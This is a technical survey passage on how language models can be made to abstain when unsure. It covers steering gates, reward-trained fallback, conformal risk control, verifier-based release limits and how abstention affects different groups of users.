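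On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, steering had no detectable effect on abstention, with or without the gate, even though the probes worked. Sending a stock "I can't solve this" whenever the probe's reading is high enough would avoid that problem. It would also have been a useful control on the Qwen models, to show whether steering adds anything to the probe.

### *Dr. No*: scaling the push

*Dr. No*, the abstention method for models that read images, builds a steering vector that strengthens the three sparse autoencoder features most active when the model abstains correctly and weakens the three most active when it answers correctly. Like the request-level refusal gates, the method takes a single reading at the end of the prompt.

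The reading u is the average activation of the abstention features. The gate is 1/(1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T)), where τ is halfway between the average readings for unanswerable and answerable training examples, and T is a quarter of the distance between those averages. A typical unanswerable question therefore gets 88% of the full steering strength and a typical answerable one gets 12%. With the optional minimum set to 0.2, these become 90% and 30%. The paper reports no results with a minimum, so there is no evidence on whether mixing in some fixed steering helps.

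The table gives results for LLaVA 1.6 on UNK-VQA, a set of questions about images, and for Qwen3.5-2B on three mathematics sets from AbstentionBench. The figures are the percentages of answerable questions that the model got right and of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

| Method | Images: answerable | Images: unanswerable | Maths: answerable | Maths: unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
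| Unsteered | 37.5 | 33.2 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| Instruction to abstain if unsure | 6.1 | 93.8 | 67.5 | 82.4 |
| Threshold on entropy | 29.0 | 49.8 | 68.0 | 86.0 |
| Constant bonus for "Unanswerable" | 29.4 | 53.8 | – | – |
| *Dr. No* | 31.5 | 50.3 | 69.2 | 88.2 |

*Dr. No* beats the entropy threshold on both kinds of question in both settings. The constant bonus, a fixed intervention that adds 2 to the raw score of the "Unanswerable" option on every question, comes closer on images. By the paper's main measure, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, the bonus scores 38.0 and *Dr. No* scores 38.7, with a 95% interval from 38.0 to 39.5. The paper's main comparison uses a bonus of 1, which scores 36.3. Choosing the bonus of 2 after seeing the test results slightly inflates its score, but most of the gate's apparent advantage over a constant bonus came from a poorly chosen constant. The ablations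 never switch the gate off, so they can't show how much gating itself helps.

Whether the gate is worth using also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. On images, the gate loses 6.0 right answers per 100 answerable questions and gains 17.1 justified abstentions per 100 unanswerable ones. If a right answer and a justified abstention count equally, and leaving aside wrong answers to answerable questions, the gate helps only when more than about 26% of questions are unanswerable. On mathematics, the break-even point is about 11%.

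The results also depended on why a question was unanswerable. In a test with matched pairs, the model had to answer one question and abstain on an unanswerable version of it. When the unanswerable question didn't fit the image, *Dr. No* got both right in 57.6% of pairs, compared with 54.9% for the best threshold on uncertainty. When the only problem was that the right answer was missing from the options, *Dr. No* got both right in 30.2% of pairs, compared with 41.3% for a threshold on the answer's probability. The features came partly from mismatched images and questions, which probably explains the difference.

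### Training Chow's rule into the model

Developers can also train a model to abstain, which removes the need for a runtime gate. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for falling back on a safe option such as "I don't know". A model that maximizes its average reward should fall back when its chance of success is below c, which is Chow's rule with A/W = 1 − c.

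Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find this policy. In a maze task with c at 0.3 or more, the model soon fell back every time. It then had no successes to learn from, much like a cautious controller that turns itself off. Arora and colleagues instead maximized

(1 − c)·log(chance of success) + c·log(1 − chance of error)

Suppose a fraction e of attempts at a problem fail. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best policy is to attempt the problem every time if e is at most 1 − c, and with probability (1 − c)/e otherwise. With c = 0.8 and e = 0.9, the model would still attempt the problem about 22% of the time. This policy softens Chow's rule, so the model keeps practising on hard problems.

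On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, training with c = 0.8 cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. If the original model answered every problem, it got 20.9% right, so the trained model got about 17.8% right and abstained on about 73%. About two thirds of the answers the trained model gave were right.

That is a large improvement, but the model is still less cautious than Chow's rule requires. At c = 0.8, the cautious model's average reward is about 0.76, while a model that always abstained would earn 0.80. An accuracy of two thirds justifies answering only if an error is less than three times as bad as an abstention, but at c = 0.8 it is five times as bad. The softened objective would produce this kind of gap. Even so, on two Qwen3 models this training gave more right answers at a lower error rate than training the model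 to state calibrated confidence and then applying a threshold.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

Chow's rule depends on a calibrated probability. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of that name, limits the average loss without one. For abstention, the procedure has three steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers.
2. For each possible threshold, count the questions that the model would answer wrongly.
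3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the limit α.

The added 1 allows for the chance that the model also gets the next question wrong. With 499 questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold can leave at most 24 wrong answers.

The guarantee is that the probability of the model answering the next question wrongly is at most α. This holds however badly calibrated the signal is, though a poor signal leads to more abstentions. But the probability is an average over possible calibration sets and questions, and the guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new question is as likely as any other to have been in the calibration set. A model update or a change in users can break that assumption.

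The limit also counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. If the model answers only 100 of the 499 questions and gets 24 wrong, it meets the 5% limit, yet 24% of the answers users see are wrong. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) measured this gap for a related method on medical exam questions. The method released wrong answers to 12.8% of all questions, but 20.6% of the answers it released were wrong.

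### A limit on the answers that users see

Khosravi and Huo designed a method, CSA, to limit errors among released answers while the model keeps changing. Their example is a hospital that updates its medical model every week. A *verifier*, a program with fixed rules, checks each answer for problems such as a wrong dose, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail the check.

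For each of 15 candidate thresholds, CSA keeps a running balance that starts at 1, like that of a gambler betting that the threshold is safe. Whenever the threshold would release an answer, the balance is multiplied by

1 + λα if the answer passes, or 1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails

where λ is the size of the bet. If the true failure rate is α or higher, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance that the balance *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A balance that high is therefore strong evidence that the threshold is safe. CSA releases answers using the most permissive threshold that has passed this test, and releases nothing until one has.

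Suppose α is 30% and λ is 0.5. Each pass multiplies the balance by 1.15, and each failure multiplies it by 0.65. Testing 15 thresholds with a total δ of 0.1 requires each balance to reach 150. This takes about 60 answers at a failure rate of 10% and about 195 at 20%. At 30%, the balance tends to shrink. The gate can therefore open sooner when the signal separates good answers from bad ones more clearly.

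Under the theorem, the share of released answers that have failed the check stays at or below α plus an allowance at all times, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The allowance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers released and grows if the model's reliability drifts. The theorem requires that the score be fixed before each verdict, that failures become more common as the threshold loosens, and that a threshold stay approximately safe once it becomes safe. It doesn't require exchangeability.

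On the medical exam questions, 31.5% of ungated answers failed the check. With a limit of 20%, CSA released 39.4% of answers, and 11.4% of those failed. Across 480 simulated runs on eight datasets, Khosravi and Huo counted no violations by CSA, whereas simple online methods often exceeded the limit. They started counting only after 500 released answers, which leaves out the early period the hospital worries about most. On competition mathematics with a 40% limit, the running failure rate reached 57.7%, which they didn't count as a violation because it was within the allowance. When they arranged questions in deliberately difficult orders, CSA released nothing in 9 of 16 settings.

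### When the verifier is wrong

Khosravi and Huo also tested CSA with an unreliable verifier, in a simulation without a language model. They set the limit at 30% and flipped a random share of the verdicts. The last column of the table gives the true failure rate that their figures imply.

| Verdicts flipped | Answers released | Released answers that failed the check | Implied true failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
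| 0% | 59.8% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| 5% | 52.0% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 46.3% | 20.5% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 35.0% | 21.7% | 2.8% |

If a share p of verdicts is flipped and a share f of answers is truly bad, the verifier fails a share p + (1 − 2p)f of answers. Solving for f gives the last column. This assumes that the reported risk counts the flipped verdicts. The assumption fits the results, because the reported failure rate rose with the noise even though CSA released fewer and safer answers, which should have lowered the true rate. At 20% noise, nearly all the recorded failures were good answers with a flipped verdict. The noise made CSA withhold many answers it could have released, but it did not reduce safety.

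Random flips are a mild test, however. The guarantee limits the share of released answers that the verifier *fails*, not the share that is wrong or harmful. If a verifier never fails a good answer but misses half of the bad ones, a 5% limit allows 10% of released answers to be bad. For example, a correct dose of the wrong drug might pass every rule that the hospital's program checks. Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect verifiers as an open problem, so developers have to measure the verifier's misses separately, by sampling the answers it passed.

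### Who gets the errors and who gets the abstentions

An average can also hide differences between groups of users. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021) that abstaining on low confidence can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Across five image and text datasets, abstaining raised average accuracy but often helped some groups much more than others, and it sometimes lowered a group's accuracy.

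Abstaining on low confidence can widen the accuracy gap between two groups when a model makes confident mistakes about one of them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from each group and gets 90 right in the first and 70 in the second. The gate withholds the 20 least confident answers in each. In the first group, these include 8 of the 10 mistakes, so accuracy on the remaining answers rises to 97.5%. In the second, most mistakes are confident, so the withheld answers include only 6 of the 30 mistakes. Accuracy there stays at 70%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 27.5.

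Recent work on language models has paid less attention to this. *Dr. No* warns that the effects of its steering may be uneven for inputs unlike its training examples, such as those in low-resource languages, and leaves the risk untested. Khosravi and Huo give results by difficulty for their competition mathematics test, where the limit on failures was 40%:

| Difficulty | Accuracy before gating | Answers released | Accuracy of released answers |
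|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| Level 3 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| Level 4 | 47% | 31% | 60% |
| Level 5 | 26% | 6% | 51% |

Here the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest problems narrowed from 63 points to 38. The gate met its 40% limit on wrong answers overall, but someone who asked only the hardest problems would get an answer 6% of the time, and 49% of those answers would be wrong. A group of users who tend to ask harder questions, or who write in a language the model handles less well, could also get few answers and a higher error rate than the limit allows.

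Calibrating the signal separately for each group would make Chow's threshold right for all of them, though it wouldn't equalize how often they get answers. Guaranteeing a limit for each group also requires labelled data from that group. With a limit of 1%, developers need at least 99 labelled questions from a group before conformal risk control can release any answers to it.
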